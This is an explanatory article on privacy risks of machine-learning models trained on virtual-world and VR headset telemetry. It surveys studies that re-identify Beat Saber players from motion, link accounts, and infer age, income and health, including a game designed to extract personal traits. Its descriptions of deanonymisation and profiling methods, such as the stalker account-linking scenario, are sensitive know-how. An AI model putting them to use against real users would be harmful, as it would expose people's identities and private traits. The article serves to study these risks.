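# Ethical and privacy risks of AI systems that learn from user and avatar behaviour in virtual worlds

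## What virtual worlds record and how models learn from it

A virtual world is a shared computer-generated environment in which people act through avatars, the figures that represent them. Text-only versions appeared in the late 1970s. People now enter virtual worlds from phones, consoles and computers, as on Roblox, a platform where users build games for one another. They can also enter through extended reality (XR), which covers virtual, augmented and mixed reality and usually involves wearing a headset.

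All of these systems produce telemetry, a stream of measurements of what the user does. The software needs much of it to run, but researchers and companies now also train machine-learning models on it to identify players, decide how a platform treats them, and play the way people do. The same few minutes of ordinary play can serve all three purposes.

### What a headset and a screen record

The basic measurement on a headset is motion data, meaning the positions and rotations of the user's head and hands over time. Meta's privacy policy for its Quest headsets (Meta, 2026) lists many other kinds of data. Users can turn on hand and body tracking and, on the Quest Pro, eye and facial expression tracking. The headset may measure the room, including the size of walls and objects and their distance from the wearer. The microphone picks up speech, which also drives the avatar's lip movements. Meta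 also logs purchases, apps, virtual events attended, and how well people play.

Most of the optional body measurements begin as camera images. According to Meta's *Hand and Body Privacy Notice* (2025), software on the headset finds key points such as knuckles, arms and torso, fits a generic body model over them, and deletes the images immediately. According to Meta's *Natural Facial Expressions Privacy Notice* (2025), the headset also reduces images of the wearer's face to generic expressions, such as a broad smile or a frown, which animate the avatar. Deleting the images protects the wearer, but it protects less against a model that learns from movement, because such a model learns from the estimated poses and makes little use of the images.

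On an ordinary screen, a virtual world can record key presses and clicks, the character's position, and what the player buys, writes and says, but not body movement. In the privacy policy that took effect on 30 April, Roblox (2026) states that it collects information from users' "game state" to detect rule-breaking, information about how they handle their device for security and safety, and information about which games they play in order to recommend others. It monitors chat, and it monitors and stores voice from users aged 13 and over who turn on audio features. Roblox states that it uses movement data from VR headsets only to run the experience and does not store it.

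A virtual reality product would stop working if it did not record head and hand motion. The headset needs the head's position to draw the right view, and other people's devices need it to draw the avatar. *Truth in Motion* (Nair, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes how the hardware measures points on the body between 60 and 144 times a second and passes them to the application. In a multi-user world, the application sends them to a server, which may forward them to other users anywhere. Every party along the way receives essentially the same information. The paper compares this to a social media site that, at login, sends a scan of your fingerprint to the platform and to every user you deal with. Flat-screen multiplayer worlds have a similar constraint, because the server needs the characters' positions to show players to each other.

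Other measurements are easier to do without. If a user leaves eye tracking off, the avatar's gaze follows the position of the headset and looks only a little less lifelike, according to Meta's *Eye Tracking Privacy Notice* (2025). A headset can also use a measurement without sharing it. People operate Apple's Vision Pro by looking at a button and tapping their fingers together, but Apple's *Eyes, Hands & Privacy* (2025) states that apps, websites and Apple itself do not receive the eye input. Android Developers' *Understand permissions for XR*, Google's guide for people who write headset apps, requires an app to ask the user before it can obtain eye, face, detailed hand or room data, but lists no such permission for head position.

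Some data collection has no obvious technical reason. noyb, an Austrian privacy organisation, supported a player's complaint against the publisher Ubisoft over a single-player game. The player examined the network traffic and found that the game had contacted external servers 150 times in ten minutes. The recipients included Google, Amazon and the software company Datadog.

### From a minute of play to a trained model

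Take one minute of *Beat Saber*, a rhythm game in which the player slices oncoming blocks with two virtual sabers. Suppose the headset samples 90 times a second. Each sample covers three points, the head and two hands, and each point takes seven numbers: three for its position and four for its rotation. (The four make up a quaternion, a mathematically convenient alternative to three angles.) So the stream is

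3 points × 7 numbers × 90 samples = 1,890 numbers per second,

or 113,400 for the minute. At four bytes a number this comes to about 0.45 megabytes a minute and 27 an hour, roughly half of what a typical music stream uses. UploadVR, a trade news site, reported a similar estimate by the Stanford researcher Jeremy Bailenson, who counted 18 types of movement at up to 90 times a second and arrived at about two million records in 20 minutes. With 21 numbers per sample the total is nearer 2.3 million; three angles in place of each quaternion would give Bailenson's 18. Either way the stream is rich in detail and very cheap to send and keep.

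Motion data leaves a lasting record only if someone saves the stream, and many *Beat Saber* players do so themselves. They install leaderboard extensions and submit a motion recording with each score, which the leaderboard publishes so that others can check for cheating. For *Berkeley Open Extended Reality Recordings 2023 (BOXRR-23)*, Nair, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) downloaded these public recordings in April 2023, together with others from the painting app *Tilt Brush*. They removed player IDs and pseudonyms and converted everything to one file format. The resulting dataset holds 4,717,215 recordings from 105,852 people. Each file contains the motion data, a log of events such as the blocks in play, and a description of the hardware and software, and the average file is just under a megabyte.

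The players uploaded their recordings voluntarily, and the licence, which the researchers drew up with their university's ethics committee, forbids attempts to identify anyone. But uploading a recording to prove a high score is rather different from agreeing to join a machine-learning dataset. Privacy lawyers discuss this problem under purpose limitation, the principle that data collected for one stated purpose should not be used for an incompatible one. Removing names also leaves the movement data intact, which matters if people can be identified by how they move.

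Researchers rarely feed raw numbers straight into a simple model. Xu, Wang and Lu describe the usual preparation, called feature extraction, in *A Review of Motion Data Privacy in Virtual Reality*. Researchers resample the recordings to a common length, cut them into short windows of time, and summarise each window. One common method computes five statistics (maximum, minimum, median, mean and standard deviation) for each of three body parts along each of six dimensions, three of position and three of rotation. That gives 5 × 3 × 6 = 90 features per window. With one-second windows, our minute of play becomes 60 rows of 90 numbers. One number in each row is the maximum height of the head, which partly reflects how tall the player is.

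Each row then needs a label, the answer that the model should learn to give. In *SoK*, a systematic review of research on XR motion privacy, Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues (2026) point out that the features and the learning algorithm can often stay the same while only the labels change. A model learns to recognise people if the labels are player IDs, and to predict gender if the labels are genders. So it is hard to tell from a dataset alone what someone will eventually use it for.

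In training, the algorithm predicts a label for each row, compares it with the true label, and adjusts the model to reduce the error. Researchers then test the model on recordings they held back, and the measured accuracy depends heavily on which recordings those are. In a study of 61 people in a VR training exercise, summarised by Xu and colleagues, the best model identified users with about 91 per cent accuracy when the test data came from the same session as the training data. Across two sessions, the models' average accuracy fell by more than half. A model can learn patterns specific to what a person was doing that day rather than traits that stay stable over time.

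Once trained, the model can be used on people who were never in the training data, or on the same people under a different name. Deleting a player's recordings does not by itself remove what the model has learned from them.

### Three kinds of model

Models can use recorded behaviour to identify or profile users. Identification means matching a recording to one person among a set of known people. Profiling is broader and means automatically using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Profiling does not require a headset. Brookings, the American think tank, notes in a guide to data-driven game design that ordinary play can show how impulsive players are and how willing they are to play with others.

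A second kind of model is used to decide what happens to users, such as whom they play against, what the game shows them and whether a moderator mutes them. Roblox told Ofcom, the British communications regulator, that it may prompt a user to complete another age check if the first classed them as a younger child but their pattern of play over time looks like a teenager's or an adult's. The system relies on an estimate of the user's age, but the user notices the request for another check. Moderation can draw on play in the same way. Worlds, Meta's social VR space, keeps a rolling recording of the last few minutes, which Meta deletes unless somebody files a report. Meta uses reported recordings to investigate and to help train its systems against harmful behaviour. The recordings include other users' voices and actions, so a person can end up in the training data because a stranger nearby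 filed a report.

In imitation learning, a model learns to choose the action that a recorded person chose in the same situation. The training data must include action labels, which record what the player did at each video frame. A related type of model, called a world model, predicts what the environment will look like next from what has happened and what the player does. Models can also learn to imitate people from motion recordings. Nair and colleagues collected their *Beat Saber* and *Tilt Brush* data for security research, but they suggest it could also train generative models of natural human movement.

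These models pose different risks. A profiling model can do harm by being accurate, because it exposes something the person had kept private. With a model that makes decisions, the first concern is errors and who bears the consequences. An imitation model may never single anyone out, so disputes are more likely to be over whether players agreed to supply the skill and who profits from it. A safeguard against one problem can easily miss the others. Removing names from a dataset, for example, does not help a player who objects to training a commercial product without pay.

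### Who can get hold of motion data

Potential attackers can obtain motion data without breaking into a system. Ibragimov and colleagues sort them into three groups by the point at which they receive the data during normal operation.

The device maker, or whoever runs the headset's operating system, receives the data first and at its highest quality, before any software protection has altered it, and may control whether that protection is on. To fix tracking faults, for example, Meta stores estimated body proportions and poses on its servers for users outside Illinois and Texas, two states with biometric privacy statutes. It cuts the link to the account after 45 days and keeps the data for up to a year. Device makers are restrained by being publicly known, since misuse can bring lawsuits and bad press.

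App developers and other users can also capture motion from the live stream. Developers receive it through the platform's programming interface, and other users can film an avatar and recover its joint movements from the video. This access is hard to trace, but the data is often worse, because a developer may get only some of the channels and a bystander's clip may be short or shot from a bad angle. Meta warns that people nearby may record and share a user's avatar in public virtual spaces, and that it does not control what third-party apps do with hand and body data.

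Finally, some parties get recordings later, from public datasets, application logs or leaderboards. They need no contact with the user, and if the files are public it may be impossible to establish who took them. They are limited to what the recording preserved. Across all these positions, the party with the best data is the easiest to hold responsible, while those who are hardest to trace have less to work with, though the *Beat Saber* files suggest that their data can still be very good.

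The review covers 134 papers, of which 62 are on attacks, 50 are on defences, and the rest are surveys, datasets and similar work. Of the 134, 100 appeared after August 2022. Among the attack papers, 49 concern recognition, while only eight deal with health and physiology, eight with demographics, seven with mental or emotional states, and three with behaviour, intentions and preferences, with some papers counted in more than one category. Forty of the attack papers involve head movement, and one involves the face.

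These counts reflect what researchers have studied and should not be read as a ranking of dangers. Recognition is convenient to study because user IDs in a dataset already serve as labels, whereas researchers studying depression or income have to ask people. The review also excludes flat-screen play and models that match, moderate or imitate players. There is no comparable body of attack papers for most of what a platform like Roblox does with behavioural data, and the evidence comes from company statements, regulators and occasional complaints.

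### Fairness, accountability and transparency

Lawyers and computer scientists give "fair", "accountable" and "transparent" various technical meanings. In plain terms, a system is fair if its mistakes and burdens do not fall much more heavily on some people than on others, and if the people whose behaviour trained it could reasonably have expected that use. It is accountable if an identifiable organisation is responsible for the result and the person affected can get it reviewed and reversed. It is transparent if people can find out what the system records, and what a model infers or decides from those records, early enough to act on the information.

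An important measure for the Roblox age check is the false positive rate, the share of accounts with a correct age that the model wrongly flags. A rate of 1 per cent across ten million such accounts would mean 100,000 mistaken prompts. If those prompts went mostly to disabled children whose controls make their play look unusual, the system would be unfair even if its average accuracy were excellent. Accountability would depend on whether a child who fails the second check can reach someone with the power to correct the result.

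Publishing a notice is not enough for transparency, because someone could read all of it, understand correctly what the headset collects, and still badly underestimate what a model could do with the data. Meta tells users that its abstracted hand and body data "is not unique to you" because it rests on generic models and standardised values. It gives the example of an estimated hand size of 1, which many people would share. That is surely right about hand size, but the same assurance also covers pose data, and a long sequence of poses carries far more information than one measurement. Studies have identified people from sequences of head and hand movement.

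## Identifying Beat Saber players by how they move

Nair, Guo and colleagues (2023) were the first to identify virtual reality users by how they move in a group of tens of thousands, in *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users*. Their study used data from 55,541 *Beat Saber* players in more than 40 countries, who played on their own equipment, with more than 20 types of device among them. The largest earlier experiment had 511 participants, who watched 360-degree videos in a laboratory.

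The study used 2,669,886 recordings supplied by the administrators of BeatLeader, one of the leaderboard extensions that publish a motion recording with each score. A typical player had 14 recordings of about three minutes each. BeatLeader told players in its privacy policy that anyone on the internet could see their recordings, and that these might contain personally identifiable information and might be used for data analysis. The university's ethics board exempted the study from full review because the data was already public. After getting their first results, the researchers worked with BeatLeader to notify players through its social media channels.

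### From one sliced block to one player

Nair and colleagues trained on two-second samples rather than whole songs, with each sample centred on the moment a saber hits a block. For the second before the hit and the second after it, they computed the usual five statistics for each of the seven position and rotation numbers for the head and each hand. That gives 5 × 7 × 3 = 105 features per second, or 210 per sample. They then added 22 features that describe the movement relative to the block, bringing the total to 232. These cover where the block was, which way the player had to cut it, how fast and at what angle the saber went through, and how early or late the saber arrived.

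The 22 extra features describe the block, which allows a fairer comparison between players. A low swing to the left is little help in identifying a player if the block was low and on the left. In a trial with 500 players, the researchers identified the player in 14.8 per cent of samples using the block features alone, 80.1 per cent using one second of motion statistics alone, and 93.2 per cent using all 232 features. When they pooled 15 samples for each player, they identified all 500.

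The learning algorithm, LightGBM, builds a long series of small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the ones before. The time and memory it needs grow with the square of the number of people to tell apart. The researchers projected that a single model for all the players would need over a week of training and nearly four terabytes of memory, so they divided the players into ten groups of about 5,500 and trained one model for each. Every model matches a new recording to someone in its own group, but the model whose group includes the right player usually has the highest confidence.

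The researchers then reshuffled the players into ten new groups and trained ten more models. Both sets of models tend to assign a high probability to the right player but differ on the wrong ones, so adding their log probabilities filters out some mistakes. Finally, the researchers used a separate batch of recordings to find players whom the twenty models confused with one another, and trained five more models to tell those players apart. One set of ten models was right about 90 per cent of the time, the two sets together 91.0 per cent, and all twenty-five models 94.3 per cent.

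Nair and colleagues divided the data by session, a run of recordings with no break longer than ten minutes, to keep the model from relying on details of a single sitting, such as where in the room a player stood. They used 70 per cent of each player's sessions for training, 10 per cent for the final test, and the rest for tuning and for finding the lookalikes. The training and test sessions almost always took place on different days. The model also could not recognise players by their favourite songs, because the data held at most one recording of each player on each song.

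The model trained on five minutes of movement per player. It then picked the right person out of 55,541 in 94.33 per cent of cases from 100 seconds of new play, 73.20 per cent from 10 seconds, and 48.45 per cent from a single two-second sample. Random guessing would be right about 0.0018 per cent of the time. With 100 seconds of play, the model matched roughly 3,150 players to the wrong account, but the right account was among its top three guesses in about half of those cases.

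### Body size or movement style

The two most useful features recorded the maximum height of the headset before and after the cut, which is a stand-in for the player's height. The next six seem to measure the player's arms at full stretch. According to Nair and colleagues, these eight features carry about 12 bits of information, enough to tell apart some 4,000 people (2<sup>12</sup> is 4,096). Height and reach might therefore be enough to identify people in a laboratory study, but this study had 55,541 players, and picking out one of them takes nearly 16 bits.

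Across all 232 features, fixed body measurements accounted for 22.9 per cent of the information the model gained, movement for 73.9 per cent, and the block features for 3.2 per cent. Nair and colleagues conclude that the model identified players mainly by their style of movement. That is probably right, although the two categories overlap, since longer arms also change how far and how fast a saber travels. Liebers, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2021) provide some independent support in *Understanding User Identification in Virtual Reality Through Behavioral Biometrics*. They recorded 16 people at virtual bowling and archery, then evened out their body proportions in software. This should have made identification harder if size had been the main clue, but identification generally became easier, in some cases by up to 38 per cent.

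Practice seems to make people more recognisable. The model identified players with 100 or more recordings with over 99.5 per cent accuracy, but those with five or fewer were much harder to identify, even though it trained on the same amount of movement from each player. Nair and colleagues suggest that veterans have developed habits and respond to the same block the same way every time. Accuracy was also above 99 per cent for players in Japan and South Korea, perhaps because of local differences in style. It was lower for people using Windows Mixed Reality headsets, which track movement less precisely. The risk of being identified is therefore greatest for committed players, who have invested the most in their accounts.

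### Other games

Everyone in the study was slicing blocks, and the model used features built around that action. Nair and colleagues say the result might not apply to other kinds of apps.

Repetitive tasks make players easier to identify, but they aren't essential. In the shooter *Half-Life: Alyx*, players walk, teleport, reload weapons and solve puzzles in whatever order they like. Xu and colleagues report a study of 71 *Alyx* players, each recorded in two sessions on different days and in different chapters of the game. A model trained on the first session identified players in the second within two minutes, with a mean accuracy of 95 per cent. Frizzo, Genilotti and colleagues (2026) tested newer kinds of neural network on the same recordings in *Deep Learning for Virtual Reality User Identification*. Longer stretches of test movement consistently improved identification. The transformer,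 the design behind large language models, performed clearly worst, which the researchers attributed to the small dataset.

Moving a model from one app to another is harder. In *BehaVR* (Jarin, Cui and colleagues, 2023; final version presented at a privacy conference in 2025), 20 people used 20 commercial apps on a Quest Pro, including *Beat Saber*, the social app VRChat and a flight simulator. Each person used each app twice, typically for three or four minutes, and the models were trained on the first session. Using head and controller motion, the models identified at least 19 of the 20 people in 14 of the apps. Using facial expression, they identified at least 19 people in 17 apps and 18 in the other three. Eye and hand-joint data were less effective.

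Jarin and colleagues then tested the models on apps that they had left out of training. If the training apps were of a similar kind, body motion still gave between 75 and 95 per cent accuracy. If they were of a different kind, it gave between 0 and 50 per cent, where guessing would give 5. With only 20 people each person is worth five percentage points, so small differences mean little, but the gap between similar and dissimilar apps is far too wide to put down to that. (The paper calls some of these tests "open-world". The term there refers to new settings and new apps. The people were always the same 20.)

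Schach, Rack and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Motion-Based User Identification across XR and Metaverse Applications*. They recorded 49 people, who each spent 10 to 15 minutes in *Synth Riders* (another rhythm game), the shooter *Superhot VR*, *Beat Saber*, *Half-Life: Alyx* and a conversation in social VR. Their main model used similarity learning. Such a model turns each stretch of movement into a string of numbers, called an embedding, and training pushes embeddings from the same person close together. To identify somebody, the researchers look for the nearest embedding on file. Because the model doesn't choose from a fixed list of people, this works for people who were never in the training data, so they trained on 23 participants, tuned on 9 and tested on the other 17.

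The nearest match was the right person 83.1 per cent of the time when the reference recordings and the new movement came from the same app, and 18.0 per cent of the time when they came from different apps. Guessing would be right about 6 per cent of the time. With ten minutes of movement, accuracy rose to 100 per cent within the same app and 30.8 per cent across apps, where the right person was among the top three matches 56.0 per cent of the time. Cross-app accuracy was higher between the two shooters, where the model could recognise more than half of the players of one from their movements in the other, presumably because both involve a lot of free exploration.

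These cross-app results came from favourable conditions, since each participant used all five apps in a single visit and the model had trained on all five, though on other people. Someone trying to use *Beat Saber* recordings to find the same players in an unfamiliar app months later would find it harder. But the model trained on only 23 people, and nobody in these studies has tested cross-app identification with nearly as many players as the BeatLeader dataset contains. Schach and colleagues call the present threat to privacy "moderate at best", and in the journal version Schach, Rack and colleagues (2026) add that the risk will probably grow rapidly as models generalise better. Both judgements seem reasonable. Frizzo and colleagues cite a higher figure from the same experiment, 78.5 per cent, as accuracy across applications, but in that test the model had reference recordings from every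 app, including the one the new movement came from.

### Later weeks

People also move differently from one week to the next. *A Large-Scale Study of Personal Identifiability of Virtual Reality Motion Over Time* (2023) collects earlier results in which identification accuracy ranged from 98 per cent with 30 seconds between sessions to 42 per cent after a week, though the tasks and the number of people also varied.

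A later version of that work, Miller, Nair and colleagues' *Effect of Duration and Delay on the Identifiability of VR Motion* (2024), held the task and the people roughly constant. It used recordings of 183 people who met in social VR for a weekly class over eight weeks. Given about five minutes of movement, the model identified the right person 71.70 per cent of the time when it had trained on other parts of the same sessions. Accuracy fell to 49.18 per cent when it had trained on the first six weeks and was tested on the last two, but rose to 77.60 per cent when it was given two whole later sessions instead of five minutes.

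To isolate the effect of delay, Miller and colleagues trained on one week at a time and measured how often the model ranked the true person above one other person picked at random. Guessing would score 50 per cent. They estimate that the score falls slowly, from 86.30 per cent after one week to 74.44 per cent after seven. They also found that short samples from several sessions identify people better than long samples from a few, which puts people who play a little every day and publish every session at greater risk.

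Players also become harder to identify over time in *Beat Saber*. In *Exploring the Stability of Behavioral Biometrics in Virtual Reality*, Liebers, Burschik and colleagues (2023) followed 15 players over eight weeks. Accuracy was 86 per cent within a session and 71 per cent across two, but it could fall by more than 50 percentage points in tests on later sessions. Nair and colleagues' model performed better, perhaps because they had far more sessions per person. But BeatLeader had been collecting scores only since May 2022, so their experiment could not test whether a model would still recognise a player after several years.

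### Searching among strangers

All the accuracies so far depend on the candidate pool, the set of people the model must choose from. Identification is easier with a smaller pool. Miller and colleagues' accuracy of 49.18 per cent among 183 people would have been about 68 per cent among 30. Researchers seldom report how accuracy changes with pool size; Ibragimov and colleagues found just one paper out of 134 that measured it.

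In a closed pool, every recording belongs to a known player, so a model that must name somebody always has a chance of being right. In an open pool, the recording may belong to a stranger, and the model should then report no match. Nair and colleagues ran their main test on a closed pool and a smaller one on an open pool, with 555 players from the training data and 555 newcomers. They used the confidence of the first twenty models to decide whether each person was already on file. The system mistook 8.1 per cent of the newcomers for known players and rejected 6.7 per cent of the known players as strangers.

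An error rate of a few per cent sounds tolerable until the pool gets large. Suppose an investigator has a recording of one player and wants to find this person among a million other accounts. Suppose also that the system never misses the right account, and that its false match rate, the share of wrong people it accepts as a match, is only 0.1 per cent. The search then produces

1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 wrong matches,

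alongside at most one right one. Any particular match has about one chance in a thousand of being correct. To bring the expected number of wrong matches down to one, the false match rate would have to be one in a million. The open-pool test above posed a broader question, whether a newcomer resembles anybody on file, but at its rate of 8.1 per cent a million strangers would set off 81,000 false alarms.

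So 94 per cent accuracy in a closed pool is not enough by itself for mass surveillance. A careless investigator might still act on the matches, and the thousand people wrongly matched would probably never find out and could not object. A careful investigator could use the search to narrow a million accounts to a thousand, and might narrow those to a handful if they also knew the target's country, language and usual playing hours.

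### Linking two accounts

Linking two accounts on the same platform is much easier because the pool of candidates is small from the start. A player might abandon an account to get away from a stalker, then return to the same game with a new name and avatar. Suppose the stalker has downloaded the old recordings from a leaderboard and suspects that the player is using one of 200 accounts created that month. At the same false match rate of 0.1 per cent, the expected number of wrong matches is 200 × 0.001 = 0.2. If the player is among the 200 and the system catches the right account, a match is correct about five times in six (1 ÷ 1.2). Matching is also easier because the game is the same, the headset may be the same, and the recordings are weeks rather than years apart.

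The stalker does not need the player's legal name, because matching the new account to the old one restores the connection the player wanted to cut. Changing avatars does not help, because the new avatar reproduces the same movements. Nair and colleagues give the example of a public figure with separate accounts for work, evening gaming and adult VR, who would reasonably want to keep them apart. Those accounts are in different apps, so on present evidence the risk is less pressing than for two accounts in one game. Ibragimov and colleagues describe a more mundane danger, in which a criminal who has one account's leaked password could use motion to find the owner's other accounts and try the same password there.

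The platform can also narrow the pool of possible players with information that outsiders lack. Users would struggle to learn whether an app keeps the data needed for such comparisons. In May 2023 Jarin and colleagues looked for the privacy policies of the 100 most-played VR games on Steam, a large PC games store. They found 60, of which 10 discussed the collection of VR sensor data.

### Logging in by moving

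Users sometimes want a system to recognise them. Typing a password in a headset is awkward, and it verifies the user only at login. A system that checks movement continuously could detect if somebody else put the headset on. Frizzo and colleagues suggest applications in surgical training, access to patient data, and certificates for operating forklifts and industrial robots, where the person who took the course must be the one named on the certificate. *Versatile User Identification in Extended Reality using Pretrained Similarity-Learning* (2023) gives a social example, in which two avatars both claim to be Marc and the model identifies the real one.

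Checking a login is easier than searching for someone, because the system only has to compare the person in the headset with the person they claim to be. XR Hub Würzburg's *Motion-Based User Identification* (2026) explains that a similarity model can add a new user without retraining. It converts a sample of their movement into an embedding and compares later samples with those on file. The stored embedding, usually called a template, is what the stalker in the earlier example needed. An organisation that holds Marc's template to confirm his identity can also run it against every other account whose movements it can record. Only the organisation's rules, or a design that keeps the template on the headset, can prevent this.

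Mistakes also add up when a system checks identity continuously. If it tests the wearer once a minute and wrongly rejects the real user in 1 per cent of tests, it will challenge that user more than once, on average, in a two-hour session. Beginners would probably be challenged more often than veterans because their movements are less consistent, and so might people recovering from an injury. A workplace using such a system would need to give them another way to prove who they are.

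Public recordings make movement less secure as a way to log in. Nair and colleagues compare this to using a fingerprint login after pictures of your fingerprints have been posted online. A forger with hours of recordings of someone's head and hand movements could imitate or replay them, and the victim cannot change how they move as they would change a password. In their view, early VR users may be suffering serious consequences from having shared their motion before comprehensive defences existed.

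## Inferring age, health and income from VR play

Motion data can also be used for attribute inference, which means using a person's behaviour to predict something they have not disclosed, such as age or a health condition. This does not require knowing the person's identity. A model is trained on data from people who have answered questions about themselves, and then makes predictions about people who have not.

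### Fifty predictions from Beat Saber

For *Inferring Private Personal Attributes of Virtual Reality Users*, Nair, Rack and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,006 adult *Beat Saber* players recruited through BeatLeader's Twitter and Discord accounts. The survey had about 50 optional questions on background, health, habits, body measurements, clothing and surroundings. The only reward was a profile badge. Respondents also let the researchers compare their answers with up to 100 of their public motion recordings.

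The researchers reduced 50 of the attributes to two categories each. Marital status, for example, became "never married" or anything else. For measurements such as height, they usually left out people in the middle of the range, which makes prediction easier than it would be for someone profiling every player.

The researchers used the same small transformer design for all 50 targets. It took the first 1,024 frames of a recording, or about 11 seconds at 90 frames a second, with the usual 21 numbers per frame for the head and hands. They tuned its settings on two targets, sex and controller grip, then trained a new copy for each target, changing only the labels. Each copy took 37 minutes on average to train and test, and all 50 took about 31 hours on a single desktop computer. Someone who already has the motion data and a working model therefore needs little more than a new set of labels to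 add another target. Even so, Ibragimov and colleagues found that only seven of the 62 attack papers in their review tested more than one kind of privacy risk.

For each target, Nair and colleagues trained a model on equal numbers of recordings from the two groups and tested it on equal numbers of new players, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. They classified each player by averaging the model's predictions over 100 recordings.

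The models were most accurate about players' bodies and equipment. They correctly inferred controller grip for 91.7 per cent of players, height for 86.7 per cent, and weight and foot size for 85 per cent. They were also fairly accurate on country (81.7 per cent), age (78.3), marital status (73.3), employment (71.7), ethnicity (70.0) and income (68.8).

Results were much weaker for how often people played while intoxicated (64 per cent), sex (63), mental disabilities or health conditions (63), physical disabilities or health conditions (62) and political orientation (58). The models did not do significantly better than chance on recent Covid, caffeine, physical fitness or colour blindness. The result for sex is surprisingly poor. In a 1977 experiment that Nair and colleagues describe, human viewers judged gender correctly up to 63 per cent of the time from only points of light attached to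 six people's bodies.

The model could infer much less from a single recording than these figures suggest. It was right about income 55.0 per cent of the time and about mental health conditions 52.6 per cent of the time. Someone would therefore learn almost nothing about a stranger's income from watching them play one song, but rather more from a hundred of their recordings downloaded from a leaderboard.

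With 50 targets, two or three would be expected to pass the usual 5 per cent test of statistical significance by chance even if all the models were useless, but 41 passed. A stricter test divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of targets, which gives 0.1 per cent. By the researchers' figures, 23 targets also pass this test, including age, ethnicity and income, but sex and the two health questions do not.

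Even these figures slightly overstate the evidence. The researchers split the players into training and test groups three to seven times per target and pooled the results, so some players count more than once. For reaction time, they report 140 test cases from 98 people. Still, chance cannot explain the overall pattern. Motion data clearly contains information about age and income, but the evidence on health is weaker.

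### Puzzles built to reveal personal facts

*Beat Saber* was not designed to find out anything about its players. Nair, Garrido and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Privacy Risks of Adversarial VR Game Design*, built a game that was. Fifty people spent 10 to 20 minutes in an escape room set in a virtual office, where they had to solve puzzles to open a series of doors. Many of the puzzles were disguised tests:

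- People with red-green colour blindness could not solve one of them.
- Another made players stretch out their arms, which exposed their wingspan.
- A third made them squat, and the researchers took a shallow squat as a sign of low fitness.
- Others measured reaction time or borrowed tasks from the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a screening test for cognitive impairment.

Players also spoke passwords aloud, which provided samples of their voices. Some rooms collected nothing useful and served as camouflage.

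A game designer can prompt players to do something revealing, while someone who only observes has to wait for it. The difference is clearest for colour blindness, which gives people little reason to slice blocks differently. The *Beat Saber* model's accuracy for colour blindness was 52 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for the escape-room puzzle. Accuracy for reaction time was 60 per cent in *Beat Saber* and 88 per cent in the escape room, though the two studies divided people differently.

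The escape room's headline results need more caution. The game identified gender and ethnicity with 98 per cent accuracy, but it used voice as well as movement. It detected disabilities with 100 per cent accuracy, but only one participant reported a physical disability and three a mental one. It also estimated everyone's age to within a year and a half from their height, close vision, reaction time, cognitive score and time taken. That accuracy probably would not hold outside this sample of 50 people, in which college students were overrepresented.

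The researchers suggest that a game could estimate income from the size of the player's room, the type of headset and the power of the computer, but they did not test this. They also noted spoken answers by hand, which a commercial game would have to automate.

The participants knew that the study was collecting personal data and roughly what kinds, but afterwards none of them could correctly name more than three of the attributes. A general notice that a game collects data about play would therefore do little to warn people that a puzzle also tests their eyesight.

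### Twenty people in ten consumer apps

In *VR ProfiLens*, Jarin, Figueira and colleagues (2026) returned to ordinary apps but used more sensors. They studied the 20 people whom Jarin and colleagues had recruited for *BehaVR*, nine women and eleven men aged 20 to 40. All had a graduate education and an academic interest in computing or electrical engineering. Each spent three to four hours in ten apps, again including *Beat Saber* and flight simulators, while the headset recorded head and controller motion, hand joints, eye gaze and facial expression.

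The participants answered a survey covering 48 attributes. The researchers dropped questions that everyone answered the same way, that too few people answered, or that largely duplicated others, which left 29 attributes to predict. They asked about income but did not try to predict it, so the *Beat Saber* survey was the only one of the three experiments to test whether movement predicts income.

The researchers cut the recordings into one-second blocks and trained a separate model for each target, type of sensor and group of similar apps. They always tested on people absent from the training data. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged people who really belong to the group with the share of the group that the model flags. A perfect score is 100.

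Using head and controller motion, the models scored 65 to 94 for gender, 63 to 70 for age, 65 to 87 for anxiety, and 45 to 65 for introversion, depending on the app. Using facial expression, they scored 78 to 86 for ethnicity and 82 to 94 for stress. Eye gaze was the weakest source, with scores almost never above 70.

The table compares results from the three experiments. The *VR ProfiLens* column covers only head and controller motion in *Beat Saber*.

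| Target | *Beat Saber* survey, accuracy (guessing gives 50%) | Escape room, accuracy | *VR ProfiLens*, F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 87% | 94% within 7 cm | 100 |
| Age | 78% | 100% within 1.5 years | 68 |
| Sex or gender | 63% | 98% | 94 |
| Physical fitness | 55% | 86% | 86 |
| Income | 69% | Not measured | Not modelled |

Accuracy and F1 are different measures, so small gaps between them mean little. But the first and last columns come from the same game, and the gaps for gender and fitness are large. This may be partly because the 20 participants all used the same headset, while the survey respondents played at home on varied equipment. The survey is the better guide to what a platform could infer about millions of users it doesn't know.

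Some of the *VR ProfiLens* scores are also less impressive than they look. Sixteen of the 20 participants described themselves as organised. A program that called everybody organised, without looking at any motion data, would be right about 80 per cent of the people it flagged and would miss nobody in the group, for an F1 score of 89. The models using head and controller motion scored between 70 and 95. For stress, 13 of the 17 people who answered said yes, so the same trick would score 87, and those models scored between 81 and 90. (The trick works only if F1 is calculated for the larger group. Averaged over both groups, it would score 44 for organisation.)

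With four types of sensor, seven groups of apps and 29 targets, the study produced 812 scores before the researchers combined any sensors. Some were bound to be high by chance. In social apps, body motion and facial expression each scored 45 for motion sickness. Combining them raised the score to 75, but adding eye gaze lowered it to 59. Such swings are to be expected with 20 people, however much data each person provides.

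### Height standing in for gender

A model can predict one trait from another that correlates with it. In several groups of apps, the most important feature for predicting gender was the headset's maximum height. The scores fit this explanation, since the gender score rises with the height score across all seven groups of apps. Both are lowest in the flight simulators, where people sit down (44 for height and 65 for gender), and highest in *Beat Saber* (100 and 94). A model that relies on height will tend to misclassify tall women and short men. It could also make more mistakes about people who play from a wheelchair.

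Models probably infer other traits in the same way. Nair and colleagues think their models may have predicted employment and marital status through age. The models could also have inferred income from age, country or headset type, all of which they could predict fairly well. If so, they are likely to misjudge the income of a well-paid 20-year-old. When a model predicts a player's income correctly, the player loses the same amount of privacy however the model inferred it.

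The labels are also flawed, because most were self-reported. The *Beat Saber* survey asked whether players had ever been diagnosed with a mental disability or other mental health condition. The resulting label groups very different conditions together, includes people who recovered years ago, and misses people whose conditions were never diagnosed. In *VR ProfiLens*, participants reported whether they had felt stressed during the study, which is not a lasting health trait.

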